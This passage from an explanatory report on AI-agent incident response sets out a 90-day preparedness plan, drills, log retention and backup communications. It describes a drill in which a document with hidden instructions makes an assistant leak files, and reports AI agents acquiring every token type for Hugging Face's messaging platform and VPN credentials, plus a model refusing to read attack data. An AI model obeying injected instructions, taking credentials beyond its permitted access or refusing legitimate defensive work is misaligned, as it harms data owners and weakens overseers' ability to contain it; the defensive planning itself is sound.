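Deloitte's own research, cited by Meghnagi and colleagues, found that 74 per cent of organisations expect to use AI agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21 per cent say they have a mature way of governing them. Many of the rest will handle their first serious incident with the systems they already run. Meghnagi and colleagues lay out a 90-day plan for them. In the first month, a company lists its AI systems and checks what each one logs. In the second, it writes and practises a containment procedure for each system and decides how the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office will divide the work. In the third, it rehearses a full incident.

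A drill is more useful if staff lose a tool they rely on, because practising with every tool working teaches them the procedure but not its hidden dependencies. For a first exercise, Meghnagi and colleagues suggest a document with hidden instructions that make an assistant leak files. Twenty minutes in, the organisers could also announce that the usual log search is down or that the monitoring tool's credentials have been stolen. They should record how long it takes to detect the problem, to cut off one of the agent's tools, and to stop the agent altogether. OpenAI is developing software to halt tests by agent type or task across the company. It should test that software while the servers are under heavy load, because the controls failed under those conditions in December 2024.

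Long incidents strain responders as well as systems. Microsoft warns that exhaustion damages responders' judgement, and that AI safety incidents can expose them to violent or exploitative material for days. A one-afternoon drill won't reveal these effects, so the plan needs named replacements, scheduled breaks and a proper handover between shifts.

Log stores need spare room because an incident produces more records when the old ones matter most. Suppose a company writes 500 gigabytes of logs a day to a 15-terabyte store that overwrites the oldest entries when full, so it normally holds 30 days of logs. If runaway agents and more detailed logging raise the volume tenfold, three days of the incident will overwrite the previous month's logs. A legal hold on scheduled deletion may not prevent this if the store runs out of space. The company could buy another 15 terabytes or automatically move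 older records to slower, cheaper storage. It also needs an agreement with its model provider for extra processing capacity, and a model that won't refuse to read attack data.

Pre-approved queries are searches that engineers write and privacy staff review before anyone needs them. One might list every tool call by a particular agent version in the past 24 hours, with the account and the amount of data but none of the text. Another might find all the files that an agent's credential opened and identify each file's owner. On-call staff could run these immediately, but a search that displays conversations would still need someone's approval. This keeps most of the privacy protection and means staff don't have to argue about access in the first hour of an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a log the company can't legally keep is as useless to investigators as one it never collected.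 A company should also run each query regularly against a planted event to check that it still works.

Responders also need a second way to talk to each other. At 21:06 UTC on 11 July, OpenAI's agents confirmed that they had a working user token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. By 16:28 the next day they held every type of token the platform used. OpenAI's technical report doesn't establish whether they read any staff conversations, but they could have read the messages of anyone coordinating a response there. The agents had also taken credentials for the company's VPN, the private network staff use to reach its systems.

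The backup channel should therefore come from a different provider, with separate accounts, and should work without the company's usual login or VPN. It also shouldn't depend on the developer's own AI products. During the December 2024 outage, an OpenAI engineer who relied on ChatGPT to summarise alerts would have lost access to it when customers did. Each responder needs the key phone numbers on paper, and a way to confirm a caller's identity before acting on an instruction to shut something down or turn it back on.
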